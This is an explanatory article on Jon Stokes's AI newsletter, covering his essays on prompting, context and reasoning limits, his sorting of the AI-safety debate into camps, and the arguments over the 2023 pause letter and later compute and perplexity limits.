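# Jon Stokes's Substack on AI: Generative Models, the AI-Safety Camps and the Case for Acceleration

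## The newsletter, its author and its essays on generative AI

jonstokes.com is a newsletter about artificial intelligence that Jon Stokes, a software engineer and journalist, began on Substack in 2021. Its main subject is generative AI: software that produces text, images, video or computer code on request. Some of the essays explain how these systems work and how to get useful results from them. Others are political. They sort the people who argue about the dangers of AI into camps, side with those who want the technology to advance faster, and oppose both a pause in AI development and restrictions on models that anyone can download.

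Stokes co-founded the technology site Ars Technica in 1998, explained processors to its readers for years, and wrote a popular book on microprocessors, *Inside the Machine*. He also writes on gun policy, and his profile on the recommendation site upcarta links to Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group. New York Encounter's *Jon Stokes* lists him as Chief Product Officer of Symbolic AI, which builds AI tools for publishers and which he co-founded with Devin Wenig, a former chief executive of eBay. Its largest known customer is Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, whose deal with the company is covered in ARY News' *Rupert Murdoch’s News Corp taps Symbolic.ai to streamline financial news* (2026). According to Talking Biz News, only one News Corp team, Dow Jones Newswires, had formally adopted the software at the time of the deal. Symbolic AI says the software has raised productivity there by up to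 90 percent on complex research tasks. Stokes therefore profits when newsrooms adopt AI. This interest matters more for his arguments about what the law should allow than for his explanations of how prompts work, which readers can test themselves.

The earliest essays criticized AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias in existing systems. One of them, which a blog excerpted under the heading *If A Representation Is "A Bid For Power" Then Google Already Rules* (2021), came from a Substack called Doxa. This was apparently the newsletter's earlier name, since the essay's writer mentions having trained as a historian and Stokes studied early Christian history at Harvard. The essay criticizes a paper in which Timnit Gebru and others argued that language models absorb the prejudices in the internet text they learn from and then repeat them. It accepts that the status quo shapes the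 model and that the model's output then reinforces the status quo, a loop that Cathy O'Neil had described for financial models in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). But it argues that this is nothing new. The Roman Colosseum, with its seating by class, was also an expensive public display of the social order that helped to preserve it, and the essay says "a very big chunk" of AI ethics amounts to restating that old truth. This argument makes the field seem less original but doesn't refute it, since an old mechanism can still do harm on a new scale.

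In September 2022 Stokes began explaining the technology in a series on AI content generation. The pause letter of March 2023 led him to write about politics as well. He published his survey of the rival camps, *AI Safety: A Technical & Ethnographic Overview*, on 30 March, and two posts on what government should do in June. The newsletter's home page, which lists his posts by date, shows none between 30 June 2023 and 5 April 2025. He then published eight posts in a little over five months, most of them about using language models and understanding their limits. The others include a defence of Cluely, a start-up that sold covert AI help in interviews and exams, and a talk that he and Julie Fredrickson gave to a gathering of farmers, academics and dissidents in Wyoming. The last post, of 15 September 2025, explains why he is agnostic about AGI. In the first half of 2026 it was still the newest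 of the 94 issues listed in *jonstokes.com*, the newsletter's entry in the Reletter directory, so his technical advice predates the models of 2026.

Readers of the political essays need to know several terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and some researchers think AGI poses one. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good; part of it treats AI as a leading existential risk and funds research on the problem. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose name plays on effective altruism, began on Twitter in 2022. Its adherents want technology, especially AI, to advance faster, and they oppose efforts to slow it. The pause letter is an open letter in which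 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. An open-weight model is one that anyone can run on their own hardware by downloading its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way on 20 January 2025, as *Neuron Makers* recounts. With a hosted model, the company keeps the parameters and users send requests to its servers.

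### Prompts as searches

A large language model (LLM) predicts text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer sequence. It can produce a whole essay this way, one token at a time. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces a simple example on his weblog. After "Mary had a", the older model GPT-3 usually continues with "little lamb", because the rhyme occurs often in its training text. After "In the hospital, Mary had a", it continues with "baby" or "series of tests". The model's parameters are the same in both cases, and only the preceding text differs.

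Stokes's own introduction, *AI Content Generation, Part 1*, explains generative models from the user's perspective, without the arithmetic. He tells readers to think of a prompt as a search query rather than a command. The model translates the query into coordinates in a space of possible files, then returns the file closest to them, often after several rounds of narrowing in. Training is like a search engine crawling the web, and rewording a prompt is like refining a search.

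To explain latent space, Stokes imagines scoring pictures of vehicles from 0 to 10 on how much they resemble an automobile, a bicycle and a horse-and-buggy. A motorcycle might score 3, 4 and 0, which places it at (3, 4, 0) in three dimensions. A moped at (4, 4, 0) would lie one unit away, and a carriage at (0, 1, 9) about ten. A real image model uses many more dimensions, and it derives them from its training pictures instead of having people choose them. The resulting latent space is a compressed map in which similar things sit close together. Captions from the training data sit on the map too, near the pictures they came with. This is why people in 2022 typed phrases such as "trending on artstation" into image generators, which moved the query towards the polished work that carried that label.

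Stokes then treats three seemingly different tasks as forms of search. Generating an image means searching with text for a picture, classifying one means searching with a picture for text, and transforming one means searching with a picture for a neighbouring picture. An appendix extends the idea to all digital files. Each file is also a whole number (the bits 0010 are the number 2), so every possible song or film already exists on the number line, and a model only locates it. Stokes admits that this "sounds woo". The claim is true but explains little, because the number line also holds every possible file of pure noise, and the achievement is in training a model to find the files worth having.

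The search comparison works well as a guide for beginners, and Stokes guards against its worst misreading by saying that the model is not a database of stored images. The comparison fits text less well, because a language model has no finished answer to fetch. It builds one token by token, each choice changes the odds for the next, and the same prompt can lead to different answers. The advice not to think of prompts as commands is also dated, since developers now train their models specifically to follow instructions. The same essay's forecast about video has aged too. It said that convincing video of new *Seinfeld* scenes, made by anyone with basic skills, was probably "a matter of months" away. Google's Veo 3, which generates speech along with the picture, came out in May 2025, more than two and a half years later.

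### Why the context decides the quality

When Stokes returned in April 2025, he wrote for people who wanted to use these models at work. *How to Do Real Work With LLMs, Part 1* distinguishes such work from showpieces like 3D flight simulators and Turing tests. The sequel, published nine days later, is about managing context.

The context is everything the model receives as input when it computes the next token: the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and its own unfinished answer. The context window is the most text it can process at once. According to *An AI haters guide to code with LLMs (The How-to)* (2026), 200,000 tokens counted as a long window in early 2025, and a year later the most expensive models took a million. A coding tool such as opencode uses part of the window for its own instructions and a description of the available tools, which it puts before the user's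 request.

Everything a model brings to a task comes from its parameters, which training has fixed, or from the context, and an ordinary user can change only the context. Stokes builds his practical advice on this. YesPress' *The Many Lives of Jon Stokes* quotes his rule that the value of an output rises with the quality of the input context and that "the scaling function is sigmoid", meaning S-shaped. At the bottom of the curve, small improvements in the context hardly help. In the steep middle, a few relevant facts change the output a great deal. At the top, more polishing brings almost nothing.

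An editor on a local paper might ask a model to tighten this sentence: "The council is slated to vote on Tuesday on $4.2 million for road repairs, which is a big increase on last year." The model might return: "The council votes Tuesday on $4.2 million for road repairs, a big increase on last year." This is shorter but otherwise no better. If the editor adds the paper's rule that comparisons need figures, last year's budget line of $3.5 million, and a notice moving the vote to Thursday, the model can write: "The council votes Thursday on $4.2 million for road repairs, up 20 percent from $3.5 million last year." The model is the same, but "Thursday" is now a likely next word because the notice is in the context, just as "baby" became likely once Mary was in hospital. If the editor had asked for a precise comparison without supplying last year's figure, the model might well have made one up.

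Pasting in the paper's whole archive may make the editor's results worse. Willison passes on a warning that every token in the context affects what the model does, "for better or worse". The remedies he lists include pruning irrelevant material, replacing a long exchange with a summary, and storing notes in a file outside the context until the model needs them. Long contexts also cost more and slow the response, and a model that accepts a million tokens may still reason badly across them. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) argue that language models fail at complex reasoning over large parts of their input because their attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, can carry only a limited amount accurately.

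Stokes's rule still holds despite this because it is about the quality of the context, not its length. If length were on the horizontal axis, the curve could turn down again, which a sigmoid never does. But the rule then depends almost entirely on what "quality" means, and unless someone measures quality separately from the results, the rule comes close to saying that good context is whatever produces good output. It is best read as a practical rule of thumb.

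The rest of his method follows from expecting each output to be imperfect. He says generative AI produces only demos, "but some demos are useful", and that the skill lies in going quickly through many small ones. He compares the process to a roguelike, a game that builds a new maze for each attempt and usually sends players who die back to the start. *Did Claude Code Lose Its Mind, Or Did I Lose Mine?*, his June 2025 essay on Anthropic's programming agent, opens with him hours and many hundreds of dollars into such a loop, collecting product requirements, work plans and revisions of revisions. These documents seem to correspond to the treasure a player carries into the next attempt, and they serve the same purpose as the notes that Willison describes coding agents writing for themselves. Stokes answers the title's question in the subtitle, where he says the fault was his.

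### Reasoning and where it fails

During the newsletter's long silence, OpenAI and then DeepSeek released models, o1 and R1, that wrote out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Stokes covered them in May 2025 in *The Reasoning Revolution In AI*. The essay begins with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in the late 1940s was already generating imitation English from statistics on which letters and words tend to follow others.

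Next-token prediction and reasoning are closer than they sound. A model that must multiply two large numbers and answer at once has to get the product right in a few tokens. If it first writes out the partial products, each one becomes part of the context for the next step, and each step is easy. At first, users had to ask models to work this way. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models to do it. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, let it write many attempts, and adjust its parameters to make the steps that led to the right answer more likely. This training could be cheap. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on this stage for R1, while leading laboratories often spend tens of millions on a model's initial training.

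Stokes holds that models trained to predict the next token can reason if the user asks in the right way, and that this is "not a parlor trick", as quoted by YesPress. The claim that they can reason has held up well, and users usually no longer need to ask in a particular way. At the start of 2025, models reasoned step by step only when prompted, but by the time *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* appeared, most new ones did so without being asked.

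In July 2025 Stokes turned to the limits of such reasoning with *The Latent State Window and the Limits of Reasoning in LLMs*, which closely examines new research on where it breaks down. A month earlier, researchers at Apple had reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once a puzzle passes a certain complexity. Critics replied that the test itself might have caused the collapse, because it denied the models tools and ran into limits on the length of their output.

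In a game where a ball is hidden under one of three cups and someone reads out a hundred swaps, the player must keep track of one fact, the ball's position. That fact is the state, and a person keeps it in their head. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that a language model's state is in its reasoning tokens, which are the only thing that carries information from one step to the next. They add that these tokens are more like scratch paper, and that they do not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer, even though they look like a train of thought.

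Writing out intermediate steps fails when errors build up. A model that gets each swap right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a hundred swaps correctly only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that accuracy falls faster than exponentially because the risk of error depends on the accumulated context. They also derive a limit on how much state the attention mechanism can track that grows with only the square root of the size of each attention head. Past a certain point, a longer chain of reasoning can make the answer worse.

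So the limit Stokes announced in his title still had support in mid-2026, for a model that works only in its own text. Guo and colleagues propose handing the tracking to a tool. A model that loses track of the ball after sixty swaps can write a ten-line program that tracks it without error. The agents in use in late 2026 routinely run code and keep their plans in files, so the length of a task they can manage depends much less on what the model can track unaided.

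## How Stokes divides the people who argue about AI

Stokes had spent weeks drafting an "ethnography" of the AI-safety debate when the pause letter appeared, and he rebuilt the draft around the letter. The resulting essay, *AI Safety*, starts with the idea of a scissor, a statement or meme that splits an existing group into people "strongly pro and strongly con". Stokes thinks people react to a scissor before they reason about it, using the part of the brain that sorts friends from enemies.

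Stokes considers AI safety an unusual scissor because nobody has seen the thing in dispute. Campaigners against assault weapons have at least seen guns they are sure belong in the category. People arguing about AGI must first imagine a machine and then decide whether it is friendly. He illustrates this with a quarrel in which an x-risker reads a chatbot's instructions for robbing a bank and pictures a stronger model explaining how to build a nuclear bomb, while Stokes looks at the Snoop Dogg memes he has made with AI and pictures a force for good. Neither can correct the other because no AGI exists to examine.

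Stokes says people choose a side in two steps. First they look for the "correct" side by matching each participant's signals to quarrels they already know. This soon fails, because opinions on AI don't line up with opinions on guns or gender. Those who notice then either find new allies based on AI or cling to their old ones, an approach Stokes calls "Tweet through it!" On the day of the letter, he watched the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who opposes the left's views on gender, side with Gary Marcus, whom Stokes calls a "woke AI ethicist". Stokes, who is anti-woke, was cheering on a far-left account that was attacking them both. His evidence for this pattern comes from Twitter, where people who post about AI all day may sort themselves faster than everyone else.

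### The camps

The broadest camp, the Safetyists, includes everyone who voices "some degree of worry" about AI safety. Stokes divides it by what its members fear.

The people Stokes calls the "language police" worry that language models will "say mean words", spread disinformation, or help with phishing and other manipulation on a large scale. He puts Marcus in this camp, along with most of the people in media and academia who campaign on disinformation or diversity without working on AI themselves. Chernobylists fear that someone will connect a poorly understood model to a real-world system and kill a lot of people. This could happen in a spectacular industrial accident, or slowly and almost unnoticed, as when a medical model gets certain drug interactions wrong. Stokes counts himself and the writer David Chapman in this camp. X-riskers are "absolutely convinced" that AGI will doom humanity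 as soon as it arrives. Their best-known figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later made the case with Nate Soares in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

According to Stokes, the language police and the x-riskers are old enemies who find each other's worries silly, but both want to regulate or slow AI and have made a temporary alliance. The Chernobylists consider offensive output trivial, fears of mass disinformation overblown, and extinction "just sci-fi nonsense".

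The "Boomers", who can be any age, are still at the first step, fitting AI into older quarrels. Left-wing Boomers object that capitalists own the AI companies, that these companies are ruining artists, and that AI looks like a tool of right-wing power. Right-wing Boomers object that the companies' executives are sexual degenerates, that ChatGPT is woke, and that AI must be a demon, because anything nonhuman with a voice is either an angel or a demon and AI is clearly not an angel. Both groups dislike longtermism, the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today. Stokes names no individual Boomers.

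The Intelligence Deniers interest him most. He says they regard IQ as "a racist, eugenicist fiction", call artificial intelligence a marketing term for statistical trickery, and treat technical fixes for biased models as a way of protecting the status quo. In his view, they understand the debate but refuse to give up old commitments to join it. He names Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru, whom he wrote about in 2021 and credits with raising some important issues. He predicts that infighting will shrink this camp and that every advance in AI will push it further to the fringe.

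Stokes defines Safetyists by what they fear, Boomers by the stage their thinking has reached, and Intelligence Deniers by an idea they reject, so one person can belong to all three camps. He notices part of this overlap and separates the language police from left-wing Boomers by noting that the language police have paid jobs in media and universities. This doesn't explain how the two groups' arguments differ.

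### People who strain the categories

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought, signed the pause letter. His signature alone doesn't contradict Stokes's scheme, because Stokes expected the language police to side with x-riskers for a while. Marcus's reasons are better evidence of which camp he belongs to. He answered "That's 100% true" when an interviewer suggested that he feared malicious people more than malicious machines, in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the information apocalypse looms, expert says* (2023). He wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that language models are not close to AGI but could still "rip apart our social fabric". Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others signed a one-sentence statement on "the risk of extinction" from AI, but Marcus did not, according to Taipei Times (2023).

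Stokes is right about where Marcus's priorities lie, but the label makes them sound petty. Marcus told Marketplace he was afraid that people would end up believing nothing, which is a worry about whether a democracy can still argue over facts. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus explained that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, shared most of his concerns, although the two disagreed about whether such networks understand anything.

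The camps are also poor predictors of what people thought of the letter. Stokes's main technical complaint was that nobody could say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Marcus raised the same question in the post announcing that he had signed. Margaret Mitchell, who had written about the dangers of language models with Bender and Gebru, raised it too, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Marcus later explained in *I am not afraid of robots* that he signed anyway because he wanted people to speak up together, and that he never thought a moratorium was realistic.

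The label "Chernobylist" describes what someone fears, and readers can't infer from it which policy that person favours. Stokes and Chapman share this fear, but Chapman wants AI development to slow down, while Stokes is an accelerationist who wants to keep building and to use AI against the disorder that AI creates.

At 11:30 on the morning the essay was published, Stokes added a note revising his definition of an x-risker. He conceded that certain doom was an extreme position and that many x-riskers see only a significant chance of it, which they think large enough to justify slowing or stopping AGI. This view is much harder to dismiss, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent expects, on average, 160 million deaths in a world of eight billion. One reader commented that a Chernobylist can easily worry about extinction too, since it would be so much worse than any accident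 that it need only be "not obviously dismissible" to matter a great deal. The dispute is then about the probability. A sceptic who puts it at one in a million expects 8,000 deaths, and no record of past cases can settle which estimate is right.

### Bender and Gebru in their own words

Stokes's description of the Intelligence Deniers has some basis in fact. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) calls human intelligence "an ill-defined concept, based on race science". She also says that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, when John McCarthy and his colleagues used it in a grant proposal to tie together unrelated projects.

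But Bender's case also rests on an argument from linguistics that Stokes leaves out. People understand a sentence by working out what its author must have meant, so they imagine a mind behind any fluent text, even a machine's. Joseph Weizenbaum discovered this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Bender thinks the same habit leads people to imagine a mind behind today's chatbots. She also thinks high scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, don't prove that a model reasons.

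Someone who considers IQ sound could accept this argument, so it doesn't depend on the belief that gives Stokes's camp its name. The argument has also become weaker, because a reader's illusion of a mind cannot make a faulty program run or a wrong sum pass an automatic check.

Stokes also writes that this camp forbids technical solutions, but Gebru has proposed several. In The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she describes datasheets, which would tell users what a dataset is suitable for, and model cards, which would list the tests a model has been through. She took the idea from her work as a circuit designer, where the datasheet for an electronic component may warn engineers not to use it in a life-support system. One of her examples is a Palestinian man who was arrested after Facebook's software translated his post "good morning" as "attack them". Gebru's point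 was that the translation read so smoothly that nobody had a reason to doubt it. By Stokes's definition, this is a Chernobylist's concern, because people relied on a model they did not understand in a situation where its mistakes could do serious harm.

Stokes is more accurate about Gebru's politics. She concluded that such proposals achieve nothing while the industry's incentives stay the same. She wants a law requiring companies to prove they have assessed the impact of their systems, and says openly that she wants to slow those companies down.

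Bender and Gebru care about more than language, contrary to Stokes's claim. Bender's article also covers surveillance, wage theft from the workers who label training data, software that screens families for child-welfare agencies, and officials who hide behind a computer's decision. When the pause letter cited their research, the two wrote a reply with Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling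 for AI pause that cited their research*. Stokes attributes Bender's reaction mainly to her hatred of Marcus and others, when he could have answered the reason given in the statement.

Bender does distance herself from those who fear extinction. In testimony to Congress, she warned against worrying about "fantasy scenarios instead of real-world risks and harms". In a post that OODA Loop excerpts, she also rejects talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics because it implies that the two were once a single field. Gebru has been less isolated than Stokes suggests. She signed a joint statement against AI harms alongside researchers from Google DeepMind, as VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports.

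Stokes dismisses Gebru's writing on eugenics as "conspiracy theories". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the values behind much of the drive for AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". That is a claim about where ideas came from, and it requires no secret plan. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, it doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, because the danger of a machine nobody could control doesn't depend on who first imagined it.

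### Two other maps of the debate

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier sort people by the language they use and the interests it serves. Doomsayers such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio talk about safety and fear extinction. Reformers such as Safiya Noble and Cathy O'Neil talk about ethics and point to racist policing, sexist hiring software and badly paid contractors in Kenya. Warriors talk about security and competition with China, and some of them stand to make money from it.

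Stokes would call many of the reformers language police or Intelligence Deniers, but those labels seem inadequate given the reformers' actual complaints. His own division has no equivalent of the warriors. He mentions Altman repeatedly in 2023 without placing him in a camp, and he has no camp for generals, defence contractors or companies that want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Schneier and Sanders aren't neutral either. They say they agree with the reformers, and they approvingly quote a historian who calls fears of extinction "wishful worries". Stokes also doesn't fit well into their scheme, because he sells AI software but opposes the regulations that they say large companies use for protection.

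Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, reject this kind of sorting. They accept that the common picture of two camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment", reflects some real differences. The main one is how likely each side thinks AI is to escape human control. Alignment researchers also tend to count the total number of people affected, including future generations, while Ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now. But neither side trusts technology companies to police themselves, and both support many of the same policies.

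The authors then list nine questions that cut across the two camps, including whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether openly distributed models are a serious risk. If each had only two answers, there would be 512 combinations. Many answers tend to go together, so most combinations will have few supporters, but Stokes's handful of camps still leaves out a lot of people.

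Bristow and colleagues object for a practical reason. Political scientists have found that when people's opinions all match their group's, conflict becomes more destructive and stereotypes become harder to correct. They recommend "surprising validators", people who publicly say when the other side is right. Miller and Marcus did roughly this when they defended the letter together. Stokes described this well but then told his readers to pick a side.

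### Butlerian or accelerationist

Stokes offered these camps two sides, Butlerian and effective accelerationist. He calls anyone who wants to slow or stop AI a Butlerian, whatever their reason, after the Butlerian Jihad in the novel *Dune*, a crusade against machines that do the work of the human mind. He considered the Intelligence Deniers Butlerians already. He expected the Boomers and most Safetyists to join them, some from conviction and some for convenience, and everyone else to become an effective accelerationist. In a thread about the essay, he wrote that he expected society to go "full Butlerian", and "probably sooner rather than later".

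This definition leaves out anyone who is content with the present pace, or who wants to ban some uses of AI and speed up others. Stokes's prediction of an alliance of convenience has partly come true. *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), which he wrote for Blaze Media before the US midterm elections, describes a populist right and a "woke Left" united against the same technology billionaires. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, told Stokes that AI was "the central issue of our time" and that its makers were "summoning the demon", an image that Stokes had already used in his caricature of the right-wing Boomer. Bannon also repeats claims about data centres' use of water that the left-wing critic Karen Hao has made.

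Bannon expected AI to dominate American electoral politics in 2026, and Stokes lists the practical grievances behind the fight as data centres' use of water and electricity, and the loss of jobs. Stokes calls the water problem "essentially fake" but takes electricity and jobs seriously, and his own company no longer hires junior programmers. These grievances only partly fit the forecast, because a voter who wants data centres to pay for their own electricity, or companies to keep training junior staff, does not necessarily want AI to stop.

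Opponents of AI have not become a single movement either. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that people who followed AI closely condemned the violence aimed at Altman in 2026, while many others online cheered it.

The forecast also doesn't easily account for attitudes toward the large AI companies. Stokes writes in his Blaze Media essay that these companies warn the public and lawmakers about advanced models falling into the wrong hands, and argue that nobody else is fit to build them. A safety researcher could think such a company reckless for building what it warns about, while an accelerationist could think it uses fear to hold back competitors. The two would oppose the same company for opposite reasons, which a scheme based only on how fast AI should advance can't represent.

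By 2026 Stokes was dividing people differently. He now says that every fight over AI is ultimately about whether a few people or many will control it. This puts Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most powerful models, on the opposite side from the hackers and start-up founders he supports. Bannon, who would have been a Butlerian in 2023, now appears as an opponent of centralized power, like Stokes. Rachel Bovard, one of the conservatives in Stokes's Blaze essay, warns that language models may open "portals" to evil, yet she wants America to keep developing AI and tells conservatives not to "cower in a Luddite crouch". She is neither a Butlerian nor an accelerationist, and Stokes doesn't try to classify her as either.

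## His case against a pause and for acceleration

Stokes's objection to the pause letter is technical and doesn't depend on his account of which camps took which side. In *AI Safety* he argues that the letter's central demand contradicts itself, and that the only coherent version would be a halt to all AI development, which its signatories did not want.

He starts with the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", which he thinks nobody can define. When the podcaster Lex Fridman pressed Altman on how GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, Altman could cite little beyond test scores. OpenAI had also just published its evaluation tools and asked outsiders to contribute better measurements. Stokes argues that counting parameters or chips wouldn't solve the problem, because Altman attributed GPT-4's gains to many small improvements, from the choice of training data to the way the finished model runs, and no regulator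 could prevent such improvements without watching researchers very closely.

Stokes thinks a ban on scale alone would backfire unless every country enforced it "with zero exceptions". Researchers under the ban would look for ways to advance without more hardware, and their discoveries would reach a country where laboratories were still scaling up. Combining the two kinds of progress could cause a "fast take-off", a sudden jump to a godlike machine. He also thinks laboratories could not spend the pause learning to measure and explain their models, because engineers need those same skills to make models stronger. He therefore compares the letter to an order to stop building faster cars "until we can figure out what speed is and how to measure it".

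### Whether a cap needs a definition

Replying directly to Stokes in *AI #5*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed capping compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), data and parameters, or a single number calculated from all three. This is like limiting the size of a car's engine when its speed can't be measured. The limit is crude, but inspectors can check it and it does hold cars back. Mowshowitz also named a measure of performance itself, how well a model predicts the next word, which improves predictably as compute grows. He accepts that laboratories would still find improvements beneath such a cap, but he is puzzled by people who reject a safer rule because it isn't completely safe.

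Lawmakers later chose to measure training compute, the equivalent of engine size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that. For a six-month pause, "more powerful than GPT-4" could have meant "trained with more compute than GPT-4". OpenAI had not published GPT-4's figure, but it could have given it to a regulator.

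Stokes came close to this answer himself. In his postscript, he guesses that GPT-4 has fewer parameters than GPT-3, which would have made scale look much less important. About 20 minutes after publishing, he went back to OpenAI's technical report and added a passage from it. In that passage, OpenAI calls GPT-4 a very large training run and says it could predict "some aspects" of the model's performance from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Stokes explains that engineers collect all their small improvements, train a small model with them, test it, and extrapolate the results to the large one.

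This weakens his claim that nobody could say what the letter meant. A laboratory that can forecast a test score before starting a large training run can also tell whether the run will exceed a limit set on that score. Stokes solved the puzzle but did not revise his earlier argument. A narrower objection still holds, because the method can forecast only abilities that someone has a test for.

His point about small improvements holds up better. Suppose laboratories use four times as much compute each year and also get three times as much out of each unit. Their effective compute, the product of the two, grows twelvefold a year. Capping compute at its current level would still leave the threefold gain, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to stop models from improving.

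The same arithmetic illustrates his warning about leaks. Suppose the cap makes researchers concentrate on efficiency, so that the yearly gain from efficiency rises from threefold to fourfold. A country that ignored the cap and copied their methods would then have a total yearly gain of sixteenfold instead of twelvefold, while everyone else's would drop to fourfold. The leaky cap would slow most laboratories a lot and speed up the cheat a little. Such a cap could still be good, or it could be terrible, depending on who the cheat is and how far behind they started.

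Yudkowsky agreed that a ban on large training runs had to be worldwide, but he wanted one and was prepared for states to enforce it by bombing data centres. Stokes mentions the idea of airstrikes as a sign of how lawless the debate has become. Mowshowitz objects that people keep confusing private violence with states enforcing a rule.

Stokes is right that measurement helps people build stronger models, since developers train against whatever they can score. But the signatories wanted to stop certain training runs, and a laboratory that spent six months studying GPT-4 would not have a stronger model at the end. It might well make faster progress afterwards, but the signatories could have accepted that drawback without contradicting themselves. They were vaguer about enforcement. They wanted the pause to be "verifiable", but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they hadn't explained how anyone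 would verify it.

### Measuring models in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed much the same yardstick that Mowshowitz had suggested in 2023. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. To compute it, a tester runs the model over a text of N tokens, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

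L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model scored about 0.76 and began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 percent.

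On this scale, "more powerful than GPT-4" means "below 0.91". Fridman asked Altman how big a step GPT-4 was. By this measure, it was 0.08 better than GPT-3.5, or about half the distance from GPT-4 to the model that did the mathematics. Stokes could not have known these numbers in March 2023, but OpenAI could have measured them.

Log-perplexity can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do at levels no model has reached. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at roughly 0.68 to 0.70 but admits he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance with a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning.

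In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), the LessWrong user Davidmanheim objects that different companies' scores aren't comparable. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss on each token. If two models predict a 1,000-word article equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, a model that divides the article into 1,300 tokens scores 0.77, while one that uses 1,500 scores 0.67 and appears to have passed the threshold. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this difference, as long as both companies used the same test text. Davidmanheim notes that Pachocki also proposes measurements other than perplexity.

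The choice of those other measurements matters because, as overfeed.news reports from the post, writing out a chain of thought does not lower a model's perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore have missed much of what made o1 and R1 better than their predecessors. Stokes's 2023 complaint still applies here, since capability improves in several ways and a single measure doesn't capture them all.

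Perplexity does at least reflect gains that a cap on compute would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Tenobrus isn't sure that perplexity is the right metric for pacing but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But any limit on perplexity would depend on companies disclosing their scores, and Pachocki writes that OpenAI had to weigh publishing its own against showing competitors where it stands.

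OpenAI has paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It paused before the industry had agreed on any threshold, and its proposal for shared rules does not set an exact one. A company can evidently stop work on its strongest models without first defining intelligence. Getting its competitors to stop at the same point is harder and requires a common measure.

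### Imagined machines and Stokes's Law

Stokes gives people who fear extinction a different reply, based on his point that nobody has seen an AGI. If they can picture a godlike AI that destroys humanity, he can picture one that "loves us and tells us how to live forever". He asks why the god should be Dionysus and not Apollo. He has some sympathy for critics who compare the whole debate to boys scaring each other with ghost stories around a campfire.

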